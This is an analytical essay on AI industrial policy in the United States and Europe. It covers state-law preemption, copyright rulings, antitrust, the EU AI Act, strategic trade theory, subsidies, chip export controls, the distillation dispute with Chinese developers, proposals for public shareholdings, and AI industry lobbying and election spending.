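By then, proposals to override state AI laws came with more federal obligations for developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, but also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group still thought it did too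 little. Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft that combined an override with a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm) and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A company that wanted relief from state laws would have had to accept a stronger federal regulator.

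Neither draft had become law by early December. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees support for heavy regulation among the new members but points out that any bill must survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation. For now, the states will most likely keep their laws and the federal government will enact none of its own.

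Ideology explains the administration's part in this well enough, since Trump came to office promising to cut regulation of many industries. Companies also put money into the campaign for an override. The case for an override had some merit too, because fifty conflicting sets of rules would burden developers, especially small ones. Congress's own failure to regulate frontier models is harder to attribute to China, since it has never passed a general privacy law either, despite debating one for much longer. But opponents of privacy rules have also cited the race with China. AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) quotes a US Chamber of Commerce official who warned that a federal privacy bill could hold American companies back in that race.

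### Copyright

American law lets people copy protected work without permission if the copying is fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. OpenAI argued in its submission that applying the doctrine to AI was "a matter of national security". It said Chinese developers would train on copyrighted material regardless of American law, so if American companies could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". OpenAI added that authors would gain little, because Chinese models would have learned from their work anyway.

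This assumes that a company without fair use would have to go without the data. It could instead pay for a licence, at least where it can find the owners and agree on a price. Licensing would take money and time, which might matter in a close race, but that is a much smaller loss than OpenAI described.

Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in California, made a similar point in June 2025 in a case that authors brought against Meta. He called it "ridiculous" to suggest that losing copyright cases would stop the technology. If the companies needed the books as badly as they claimed, he wrote, they would find a way to pay for them. He ruled for Meta because the authors presented too little evidence of harm to their market, but he warned that copying books without permission to train AI would often be illegal.

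Two days earlier another California judge, William Alsup, had ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle the piracy claims. In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used summaries of court cases from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing search tool. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so the decision leaves the main question open. The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November.

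Legal merit explains the companies' partial success better than the race does. Before the California rulings, Sag, a law professor at Emory University, told the White House in *Copyright and the AI Action Plan* (2025) that a decision against fair use would be "contrary to precedent". Courts had already allowed Google to scan millions of books to build a search tool. Sag also thought the government should be ready to act if the courts did rule against fair use, to protect American leadership. He therefore accepted part of the race argument, but his reading of the precedents doesn't depend on it.

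The executive branch was sympathetic to AI companies on copyright but did not give them a legal exemption. Trump said on the day he launched the Action Plan that AI developers could not be expected to pay for every article or book their models learned from, but the plan itself did not address copyright. In May 2025 he had dismissed Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, a day after the office published a draft report concluding that some AI training would not be fair use. Critics suspected that the dismissal was a favour to the companies. The dismissal notice gave no reason, and the report would not have bound the courts. Copyright owners enforce their rights through private lawsuits, so the government has little enforcement of its own to relax.

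### Google and the threat of a break-up

Zuckerberg's argument had become an industry position by 2021. AI Now Institute describes a paper in which a lobby group for Google, Facebook, Amazon and others argued that four antitrust bills threatened national security, partly because they would restrict American companies' acquisitions but not those of foreign rivals. Twelve former defence officials made a similar argument in a letter to Congress. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations that big technology companies funded or were linked to. The Senate never held a floor vote on any of the four bills, and none became law, but the companies had also attacked them on many other grounds. President Biden had rejected the argument in a 2021 order, saying that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home.

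A court case is a clearer test, because a judge has to explain the decision. In August 2024, Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. The Justice Department wanted him to make Google sell its Chrome browser. In early 2025, Google's representatives cited national security in urging the department to drop the idea, and the company argued publicly that the proposed remedies would hold back American AI during a race with China.

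The Trump administration kept asking for the sale of Chrome but dropped a demand that Google sell its stakes in AI companies, saying that forcing the sale could have unintended consequences in a changing industry. Dropping the demand may have been a small act of forbearance. But Anthropic, in which Google held a stake, had also objected, and a forced sale could have hurt Anthropic, which competes with Google's own AI business.

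In September 2025, Mehta declined to order Google to sell Chrome because Google had not used Chrome to commit the violation and because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. The second reason concerns competition between American companies and would apply even if China had no AI industry. He barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, Chrome or its Gemini assistant, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. Under the final judgment, competitors that pose a national security risk may not receive that data.

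The outcome was a victory for Google, whose share price jumped, but legal caution is enough to explain it. American courts seldom break companies up, and in 2001 an appeals court threw out an order to split Microsoft. Both sides appealed Mehta's decision in early 2026.

### Mistral and the EU AI Act

France is a test of whether the argument depends on China. Mistral AI, a Paris company founded in 2023, was Europe's best hope of a frontier developer, and it most needed to catch up with OpenAI and Google. That year the European Parliament wanted the EU's AI Act to include binding rules for general-purpose models. Mistral lobbied against them with the help of Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company and owned shares in it. In November the French, German and Italian governments proposed that developers of such models follow codes of conduct instead.

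The December 2023 deal gave them part of what they wanted. It kept binding rules but applied the heavier duties, such as testing for serious risks, only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. At the time, only OpenAI's GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini were thought to exceed that threshold. Openly released models below it were also exempt from some paperwork. President Macron still complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced, and that it was far behind both the Chinese and the Americans.

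The argument therefore worked in Paris with an American rival and without any threat of war or espionage. A government can fear dependence on an ally's companies almost as much as it fears an enemy. O's connections and Macron's general enthusiasm for start-ups probably helped. Germany had its own developer to protect, Aleph Alpha. There was also a respectable case on the merits for regulating dangerous uses of AI rather than the underlying models. The result was a compromise because France could not decide alone, and the Parliament, which had no champion of its own, insisted on binding rules.

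In February 2024, before the Act was formally adopted, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million in the company. Some members of the Parliament felt deceived because they had heard so much about European independence. Mistral remained a French company, but the deal showed how quickly a champion's interests can diverge from the government's reason for favouring it.

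Europe has since relaxed other parts of the law. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* reports that the European Parliament agreed in May 2026 to weaken and delay its AI rules, which benefits American companies. Europe can't easily relax its rules for a local champion without also helping foreign rivals, because they sell under the same rules.

### Companies that ask for rules

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported him. In November Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place independent evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block dangerous training. It also included what Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls a "speed limit" on AI systems that help build their successors. Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days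 before using a much stronger model for that work. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself. The federal rules would be a minimum that states could exceed, nearly the opposite of what OpenAI and Google requested in 2025.

OpenAI had also changed its position. In May 2026 it joined Anthropic in supporting Illinois's SB 315, which would require safety reports from frontier developers. Lehane, who had once wanted to spare companies "the state stuff", now spoke of "reverse federalism", in which large states pass matching laws to create a national standard. Axios attributes the change to the laboratories having found a standard they could accept while a federal one looked unattainable. OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill is therefore weaker evidence of its preferences than support for a rule it could have prevented would be.

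David Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", and also called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. Jon Decker argues in a Washington Examiner opinion article, *Don't let government pick winners and losers on AI* (2026), that new liability and disclosure rules, along with limits on chip exports, would raise costs for Anthropic's competitors and protect its position.

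The charge fits some of these policies better than others. Export limits mainly hurt Chinese developers and Nvidia, not American start-ups. California's SB 53 reserves most of its duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it places little burden on small competitors. A speed limit would bind the leading company first, so it would be a poor way for that company to protect its lead. A government power to block training is more worrying, because established companies could afford the lawyers and would know the officials. Anthropic may also benefit from any rule that makes others do what it already does voluntarily. That interest is a reason to examine a proposal closely, but it doesn't show that the proposal would harm the public.

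The reaction in Washington fits less well with the theory that the companies control the race argument. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) recounts that House Speaker Mike Johnson answered the September appeal by warning about China, opposing a moratorium and saying that safety was the companies' own responsibility. Sacks told Amodei to go ahead and slow down, since the laboratories were the frontier. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. Officials were refusing to create powers that some of the country's leading AI companies had requested, and were justifying the refusal with an argument they had learned from those companies. Other companies, such as Nvidia, still benefit from the refusal, but many politicians now seem to believe the argument whether or not a frontier developer is making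 it.

Sacks also underestimates how hard it would be for the companies to slow down without the government. They would have to pause together, and antitrust enforcers might treat an agreement to do so as illegal collusion. The laboratories had asked Congress for antitrust legislation, and according to Saunders a bill already existed. House leaders instead scheduled a vote that week on who pays for data centres' electricity equipment.

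## Subsidies, protection from rivals and government shareholdings

A government can help a company by giving it money, holding back its foreign rivals or taking a share in it. The main economic argument for such help comes from strategic trade theory, which Barbara Spencer and James Brander, economists at the University of British Columbia, developed in the early 1980s. Until then, most trade economists had studied markets with so many sellers that none earned unusual profits. Spencer and Brander studied industries with only a few companies and found that a government could sometimes shift profit from a foreign company to a domestic one. "Strategic" refers to companies reacting to one another, and *strategic trade policy* (Spencer and Brander, 2008) points out that it has nothing to do with military importance.

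### How a subsidy can pay for itself

*Is Free Trade Passé?* (Krugman, 1987) explained the theory with an imaginary 150-seat airliner. Boeing in America and Airbus in Europe can both build it, but the world market has room for only one of them. All the customers are in other countries, so each government cares only about its own company's profit. The table shows those profits in billions of dollars, with Boeing's first.

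| | Airbus builds | Airbus stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing builds | −5, −5 | 100, 0 |
| Boeing stays out | 0, 100 | 0, 0 |

Suppose Boeing has a head start. Airbus would lose 5 by following it into the market, so Airbus stays out and Boeing earns 100.

Now suppose Europe promises Airbus 25 if it builds, and makes the promise before Boeing has committed itself.

1. If Boeing builds, Airbus earns −5 + 25 = 20 by building and nothing by staying out.
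2. If Boeing stays out, Airbus earns 100 + 25 = 125 by building.
3. Airbus will therefore build whatever Boeing does.
4. Boeing can work this out too. It would lose 5 by building, so it stays out.
5. Airbus earns 125, of which taxpayers supplied 25. Europe gains 100, which is the profit Boeing would have made.

These figures come from Bishop (2009), *Controversies in Trade Policy*, a set of slides for a textbook Krugman co-wrote. Krugman's original article used a subsidy of 10, but anything above 5 would be enough. The subsidy works by changing what Boeing expects. If Boeing thought Europe would back out of its promise, it would go ahead and build.

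### When the rival builds anyway

The result depends heavily on the numbers. Bishop's slides also cover a case in which Boeing has a better production method that only Boeing knows about. Boeing would earn 125 if it built alone and 5 if both companies built, while Airbus would lose 20 if both built. A subsidy of 25 still brings Airbus into the market, because −20 + 25 = 5, but Boeing stays because it still earns 5. Europe spends 25 so that Airbus can earn 5, leaving Europe 20 worse off than if it had done nothing.

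The plan also fails if the other government retaliates. In the original game, if the US government responds with its own subsidy of 25, both companies build and each reports a profit of 20, but each country loses 5 once the subsidy is subtracted.

Spencer and Brander give another example, in which both companies already make money. Each country earns 25 if neither subsidizes. If only one does, it earns 35 and the other earns 5. If both do, they earn 10 each. Each government does better by subsidizing, whatever the other does, so both subsidize and both end up worse off than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the usual solution is a trade agreement.

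The economists who created the theory were wary of using it. Nasar (1985), in *New Case For Protectionism*, reported that Brander and Spencer warned that protection was risky. Krugman concluded that free trade was still a reasonable rule of thumb, partly because governments would rarely know enough to pick the right industry and interest groups would take over the policy. He later said estimates of the gains were "almost always very small", according to the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian.

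### Whether AI fits the theory

The airliner market had one company in each country, whereas the United States has several frontier AI companies. Krugman argued that when a market has room for four or five firms, competition pushes profits down to the normal level and a subsidy mostly lowers prices for foreign customers. He quotes the economist Avinash Dixit's question, "Where's the rent?", where rent means profit above the normal return.

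The companies' accounts don't settle that question. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026, and that xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. Anthropic was heading for its first profitable quarter. Companies often lose money while they build something very profitable, so these losses don't prove that no prize exists. But they make it hard to put a figure on the prize, like the 100 in the table.

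Spencer and Brander note that a country with many exporters may do better to tax them than to subsidize them. The exporters undercut each other abroad, which helps foreign buyers but reduces national profit, and a subsidy encourages them to cut prices further. China has dozens of AI developers, so it may have this problem more than the United States does.

The theory also works only if the rival gives up. China's government treats AI as a national priority, and its developers have kept competing with a fraction of the computing power that American ones have. An American tax credit is unlikely to make them leave the market. The AI contest therefore looks more like the version in which Boeing builds anyway, and Beijing may also subsidize its own companies to help them keep up.

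Not all the profit would stay in America, either. The standard model assumes that a country's residents own its companies, but SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders.

An older economic argument for subsidizing research is that a company can't capture the full value of its discoveries because others copy them. Krugman accepts this, but adds that it justifies favouring domestic companies over foreign ones only if the knowledge stays in the country. Chinese developers have usually matched new American capabilities within months, so American research subsidies would not keep the results from China for long, though they may still be good for the world, including Americans. Knowledge that people pass on in person is the most likely to stay, which is an argument for attracting researchers. Data centres and power stations also stay in the country.

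Strategic trade theory covers only economic gains, but many people want to support AI companies for security reasons. A country may sensibly pay for a military advantage that never earns a profit. If self-improving AI could make a small lead permanent, the AI market might also resemble the market for airliners, with room for only one winner. Both arguments for a subsidy depend on the premises of the race argument, and strategic trade theory adds little to them.

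### What the companies asked for and what they got

In October 2025 OpenAI sent the White House science office a letter with a long list of requests, mostly about electricity and construction. Lehane (2025), who signed the letter, wrote that China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 while the United States added 51. He called the difference an "electron gap" and urged the government to aim to add 100 gigawatts a year.

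The most valuable request was to expand a tax credit. Under the CHIPS Act, a company that builds a chip factory can subtract 35% of the cost from its taxes, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). Lehane wanted Congress to extend the credit to AI data centres, the makers of AI servers, and grid equipment such as transformers. According to the letter, planned investment in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, was more than $400 billion over three years. If all of that had qualified, the credit would have been worth 35% of $400 billion, or $140 billion. Some of the spending would probably not have qualified, so the real figure would have been lower, and much of the benefit would have gone to the partners that own the buildings.

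Lehane also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers of grid parts and for producers of materials such as copper and rare earths, where he said China was distorting the market. He proposed a national reserve of the same materials. OpenAI would have benefited indirectly, through cheaper parts and shorter waits.

The requests on land, power and permits would have cost the treasury much less. The letter called for faster environmental reviews of projects on federal land, a fast track for connecting simple projects to the grid, and shorter deadlines for water and air permits. Such help mostly burdens other people. Neighbours have less time to object to a project, and other customers may pay for new power lines if regulators divide the cost badly.

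The government has acted on some of these subjects, in a few cases before OpenAI wrote. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for data centres. In October it asked the federal energy regulator to write standard rules for connecting very large users to the grid, which Lehane welcomed.

Much of the money that the government has committed, as opposed to money that companies have requested, has gone to the AI companies' suppliers. Chipmakers have received grants and the existing tax credit. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent the power company Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, and Microsoft has agreed to buy the electricity. AI companies also benefit from tax rules open to everyone, such as the immediate deduction of research costs, and most states exempt data centres from some sales tax. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts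 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for up to $200 million each. Those sums were limits on what it might buy, not subsidies or money already spent.

### The quarrel over a backstop

A week after Lehane's letter, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", according to a Bloomberg story in The Edge Singapore. Under a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay the lender if the borrower can't, so the lender charges less interest. Guarantees are easy to offer but hard to value because they cost taxpayers little unless the borrower defaults, in which case they can cost a great deal.

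Friar's remark caused an uproar. David Sacks replied the next day that "there will be no federal bailout for AI". He wrote that the country had at least five major frontier companies, and that if one failed, others would take its place. Friar said that the word "backstop" had confused her point. *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure* (Wheeler, 2025) quotes her clarification that industrial strength needs both business and government "playing their part". Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk*. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reports that unnamed officials said the idea was not under consideration.

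Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, was not reassured. Her letter, published by the committee (Senate Banking Committee, 2025), noted that OpenAI had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, more than three dollars for every dollar it made. She suspected that OpenAI was deliberately borrowing so much, and tying so many other companies to its fate, that the government would have to step in. Her letter overstated the scope of the loan guarantees by describing them as possible support for OpenAI's data centres, when Lehane had proposed them for manufacturers. The tax credit would have helped the data centres directly, as she said.

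Sacks had a good argument against rescuing a single company. If OpenAI alone ran out of money, rivals could hire its staff and take over its customers, so its investors had little reason to expect the state to save it. His argument is weaker if investors lose faith in the whole industry, because all five companies could then be in trouble in the same month. Lenders might reasonably guess that a government which calls AI a national priority would step in, whatever its officials said in 2025. That expectation can give a company a soft budget constraint even if nobody has promised to rescue it.

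### Keeping chips from China

Protection from rivals can be worth as much to a company as money, and it doesn't appear in any government budget. Export controls on chips, for example, limit how often Chinese developers can train new models and how many customers they can serve. In terms of the airliner example, the controls raise the rival's costs instead of lowering the champion's.

The United States tightened its export controls on advanced chips during 2026. Chinese companies had been using advanced Nvidia chips in other countries, and in July the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot AI of using servers in Thailand, probably to train its models. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the government had reaffirmed its ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese companies in a May memo. Stan's *White House*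 (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the accusation.

In November the Commerce Department introduced a rule limiting Chinese companies' use of some advanced computing outside China. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expected the gap to grow to twelve months or more if it lost all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that another Chinese developer, Z.AI, might delay a model from November into 2027, and that the limits would give OpenAI, Google and Anthropic more time to keep their professional customers.

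Export controls that protect other American champions from Chinese rivals have cost Nvidia sales. When the government restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it no longer needed.

The security case for the controls is fairly strong. Armies and intelligence agencies can use the same chips as chatbot developers, and China can't yet make enough good ones itself. It is also hard to call the controls protectionist when they cut the sales of one of America's leading technology companies. But the AI developers gain from the controls, so their warnings about China deserve the same scrutiny as Nvidia's assurances that sales are harmless. The government has also made its own motives less clear by letting Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue.

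### The campaign against Chinese models

Moonshot's Kimi K3 alarmed officials and some American companies in July 2026 because it was both good and cheap. Kratsios said that Moonshot had built it partly by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, and described an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the administration accepted ordinary distillation, in which developers make a smaller and cheaper model from a larger one, but treated secret copying on an industrial scale as theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and placement on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies can't supply without a licence.

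*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese developer on that list over distillation. The response consisted of efforts to strengthen American open-weight models, bans on government purchases, and technical defences. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which made it harder to extract the model's reasoning. In November The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described the government and American developers as clamping down at the same time.

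OpenAI and Anthropic had both been warning officials about powerful open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports Dario Amodei's argument that once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't withdraw access, repair the safeguards or stop misuse. This is also true of American open-weight models. OpenAI, which publishes an open-weight model itself, said that China's progress was not an argument against openness.

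American companies were increasingly choosing the cheaper Chinese models, and critics pointed out that any limit on those models would profit the makers of closed American ones by sending customers back to them. Sacks raised the possibility of regulatory capture. Huang told Axios that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage", though Nvidia sells chips to everyone and has its own reasons to want many developers. Joe Grogan, a domestic policy adviser in the first Trump administration, warned Republicans in the Washington Examiner's *Big AI subsidizes the Left — then begs Trump for protection* (2026) against letting AI companies turn patriotic language into "a protection racket". Much of his article is about the companies' politics, and it offers little evidence about the models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, feared losing access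 to Chinese open-weight models, because researchers study and modify open-weight models in ways that closed ones don't allow.

The two sides are often talking about different measures. Stopping covert distillation protects an investment from copying, which economists see as a problem in all research because it leaves the inventor with too little of the reward. A Chinese company can still compete with a model it developed itself, but users pay higher prices, as they do with patents. The case for action is reasonable if the accusations are correct, and Anthropic's count of fraudulent accounts supports them. OpenAI's Greg Brockman was more cautious about his own company's models, saying it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied them. He called distillation "definitely a technical issue".

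A ban on using Chinese models would be much closer to plain protection from rivals. It would apply regardless of how the developer made the model, and it would do little to prevent misuse, since a criminal could still download the weights. A ban limited to government agencies is easier to defend, because a model might contain flaws that nobody knows how to find.

One way to tell a security rule from a protectionist one is to ask whether it would also apply to an American model with the same abilities. Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, but the government had no detailed safety standards for American models at the time. Kimi K3 was also much weaker than the leading models at hacking. On that evidence, it threatened American companies' prices more than national security, although a later Chinese model could be a greater security threat.

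### Three proposals for public ownership

Altman first suggested a government shareholding in AI companies to Trump in early 2025, according to *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026). The idea became public in June 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders announced a far larger version. A few days later, Trump told reporters that the public could become "a partner with the companies" and share in the success of AI, which he thought would make people like AI better. He did not specify a percentage or a mechanism.

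Sanders's bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on large AI companies, payable in stock. It would cover companies with more than $200 million a year in AI sales, including data centre operators, and companies with other businesses would have to separate the AI part, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would manage the fund holding the stock and vote its shares. Sanders valued the fund at $7 trillion, and Newsday reports that it would pay out 5% a year. That comes to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per American.

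Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The incoming Democratic majorities may like it better, but Trump could still veto it.

At the start of July, OpenAI was reported to have discussed giving the government 5% of its shares, and Altman wanted every leading American developer to do the same. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, the stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. If a fund paid out 5% of that value each year, every American would get about $6. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would join, and the plan would probably need an act of Congress.

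Supporters of government shareholdings argue that the public helped to create the technology. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act bill summary* points out that companies trained their models on billions of books, songs, photographs and posts, and it quotes Altman's description of this material as humanity's "collective experience". Strategic trade theory offers another reason. In the Airbus example, Europe's taxpayers pay the subsidy of 25, but when it works, the profit of 125 goes to Airbus's shareholders. A public that pays to create a champion could reasonably ask for part of the profit.

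An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic called OpenAI's plan a "political move" to win favour with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that the companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. Lichtenberg called a public stake in companies that lose so much money "a bailout in a blazer". That description fits a purchase of shares better than a gift, since a company that gives shares away receives no cash. But owning shares, even donated ones, would give the government one more reason to rescue OpenAI, because it would lose money if the company failed.

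### When the regulator owns shares

OpenAI was offering the government a stake while the government was deciding when the company could release GPT-5.6. If the government had already owned 5% of OpenAI, and delaying a model had cut the company's value by a tenth, the public would have lost about $4.3 billion. With Sanders's 50%, the loss would have been about $43 billion. Anyone could look up that loss, whereas the harm the delay was meant to prevent might never have happened. Even honest officials could find the delay harder to order, especially if voters had come to expect a yearly payment from the fund.

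The government already has a financial interest in every profitable company, because it takes 21% of their taxable profits. When a customer leaves OpenAI for a new competitor, the Treasury can tax the profit at either company, but a fund that holds OpenAI's shares loses money. Share ownership would therefore distort the government's decisions about competition more than its other decisions. Altman's plan for equal stakes in all the leading developers would remove the reason to favour one of them over another, but the government would still have a reason to block newcomers, approve mergers and keep out cheap Chinese models.

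Sanders sees ownership as a way to strengthen oversight. In his plan, the commission would use its votes to block decisions that hurt the public, even when the government had no suitable law to use against them. That might work if the commissioners cared more about safety than about dividends. But Sacks warned that government ownership would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could let officials use AI to control information and watch citizens. His warning applies more to Sanders's controlling votes than to a 5% stake, which would give the government little say.

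Diversifying a national fund could reduce the conflict of interest. Alaska, whose fund was Altman's model, invests part of its oil income in a wide range of assets around the world, so its yearly payments to residents don't depend on the share price of any one oil company. A national fund could likewise gradually sell its AI shares and buy other investments, but it would then lose the shareholder votes that Sanders wants.

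A tax would avoid most of the problem. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, responded to news of OpenAI's offer with "JUST. TAX. THEM." A tax on profits raises nothing from companies that are losing money. Some people have proposed taxing the tokens, or units of text, that models process, which would raise money sooner. Neither tax would give the public voting rights in the companies, but Congress can restrict a dangerous model by law without owning a stake in its developer.

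## Access to officials and the views of the public

Sam Altman was able to suggest a government shareholding to President Trump personally. Such access amounts to influence only if what a company tells officials changes their decisions, and that influence becomes capture only if regulation comes to serve the industry instead of the public.

### What would count as evidence

Diaries, visitor logs and lobbying reports can establish access, but influence is harder to establish because it depends on what the official would have done otherwise. A draft rule that changed after a meeting would be good evidence, as would an official's sudden retreat from a public position. Most of the companies' successes in 2025 are weak evidence of influence because the administration already agreed with the companies on those issues.

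*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule can match an industry's wishes without the industry having captured anyone. To establish capture, Carpenter wants evidence that shows what policy would have served the public, that policy shifted away from it, and that the industry acted deliberately to cause the shift. Even the first is difficult to show for AI, because people disagree about what policy would serve the public.

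Written comments on federal policy are a form of access open to everyone. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 government requests about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This offers little support for the fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, at least through public comments. Tran and colleagues also describe a study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may cite a comment mainly to protect themselves in court.

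Frontier AI companies probably do most of their persuading outside public comment periods. In 2026 the government dealt with their models largely through voluntary agreements, export controls and direct negotiation, which don't usually include one.

### Lobbying

Companies that lobby the federal government must report every quarter how much they spent, which issues they raised, and which agencies and houses of Congress they contacted. They don't have to name the officials they met or disclose what they asked for.

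Meta spent $5.99 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, Google $3.57 million, Microsoft $2.69 million, Anthropic nearly $2 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Spending has been fairly steady at the older companies and has grown quickly at the newer ones. Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025. OpenAI nearly doubled its half-year spending to $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times. In the third quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta was still the biggest spender among the large technology companies, with $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big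 Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

These are small sums for such companies. OpenAI's half-year total was about 1% of the $200 million ceiling on its Pentagon contract.

A company may also spend heavily on lobbying because it is in trouble. Anthropic's lobbyists met members of both houses of Congress and officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury in the same quarter that the Commerce Department put export controls on the company. The controls took its models offline and left it rushing to negotiate. A company in good standing might have needed fewer meetings. Someone comparing lobbying budgets with results could therefore wrongly conclude that lobbying makes governments hostile.

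POGO quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, as saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That is an exaggeration, because Anthropic has asked for more regulation than the other leading developers have, and it spends more on lobbying than OpenAI does.

### The 2026 midterms

AI companies and their investors spent far more on elections than on lobbying. Most of the election money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for limits on such spending, gives a larger figure of over $180 million in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026),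 because it counts donations rather than spending on races and includes groups that keep their donors secret.

The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Each network supports candidates from both parties.

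Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest fight in June, in the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future had defeated a critic without gaining an ally. It may still have frightened other state legislators, but election results wouldn't show that influence.

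In the general election, pro-industry super PACs spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. In a Florida House race, the two networks spent on opposite sides, and Leading the Future's candidate, the Democrat, won. By the morning after the election, news organisations had called twelve competitive races in which AI or cryptocurrency super PACs had spent. The candidates those super PACs favoured had lost nine of them, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

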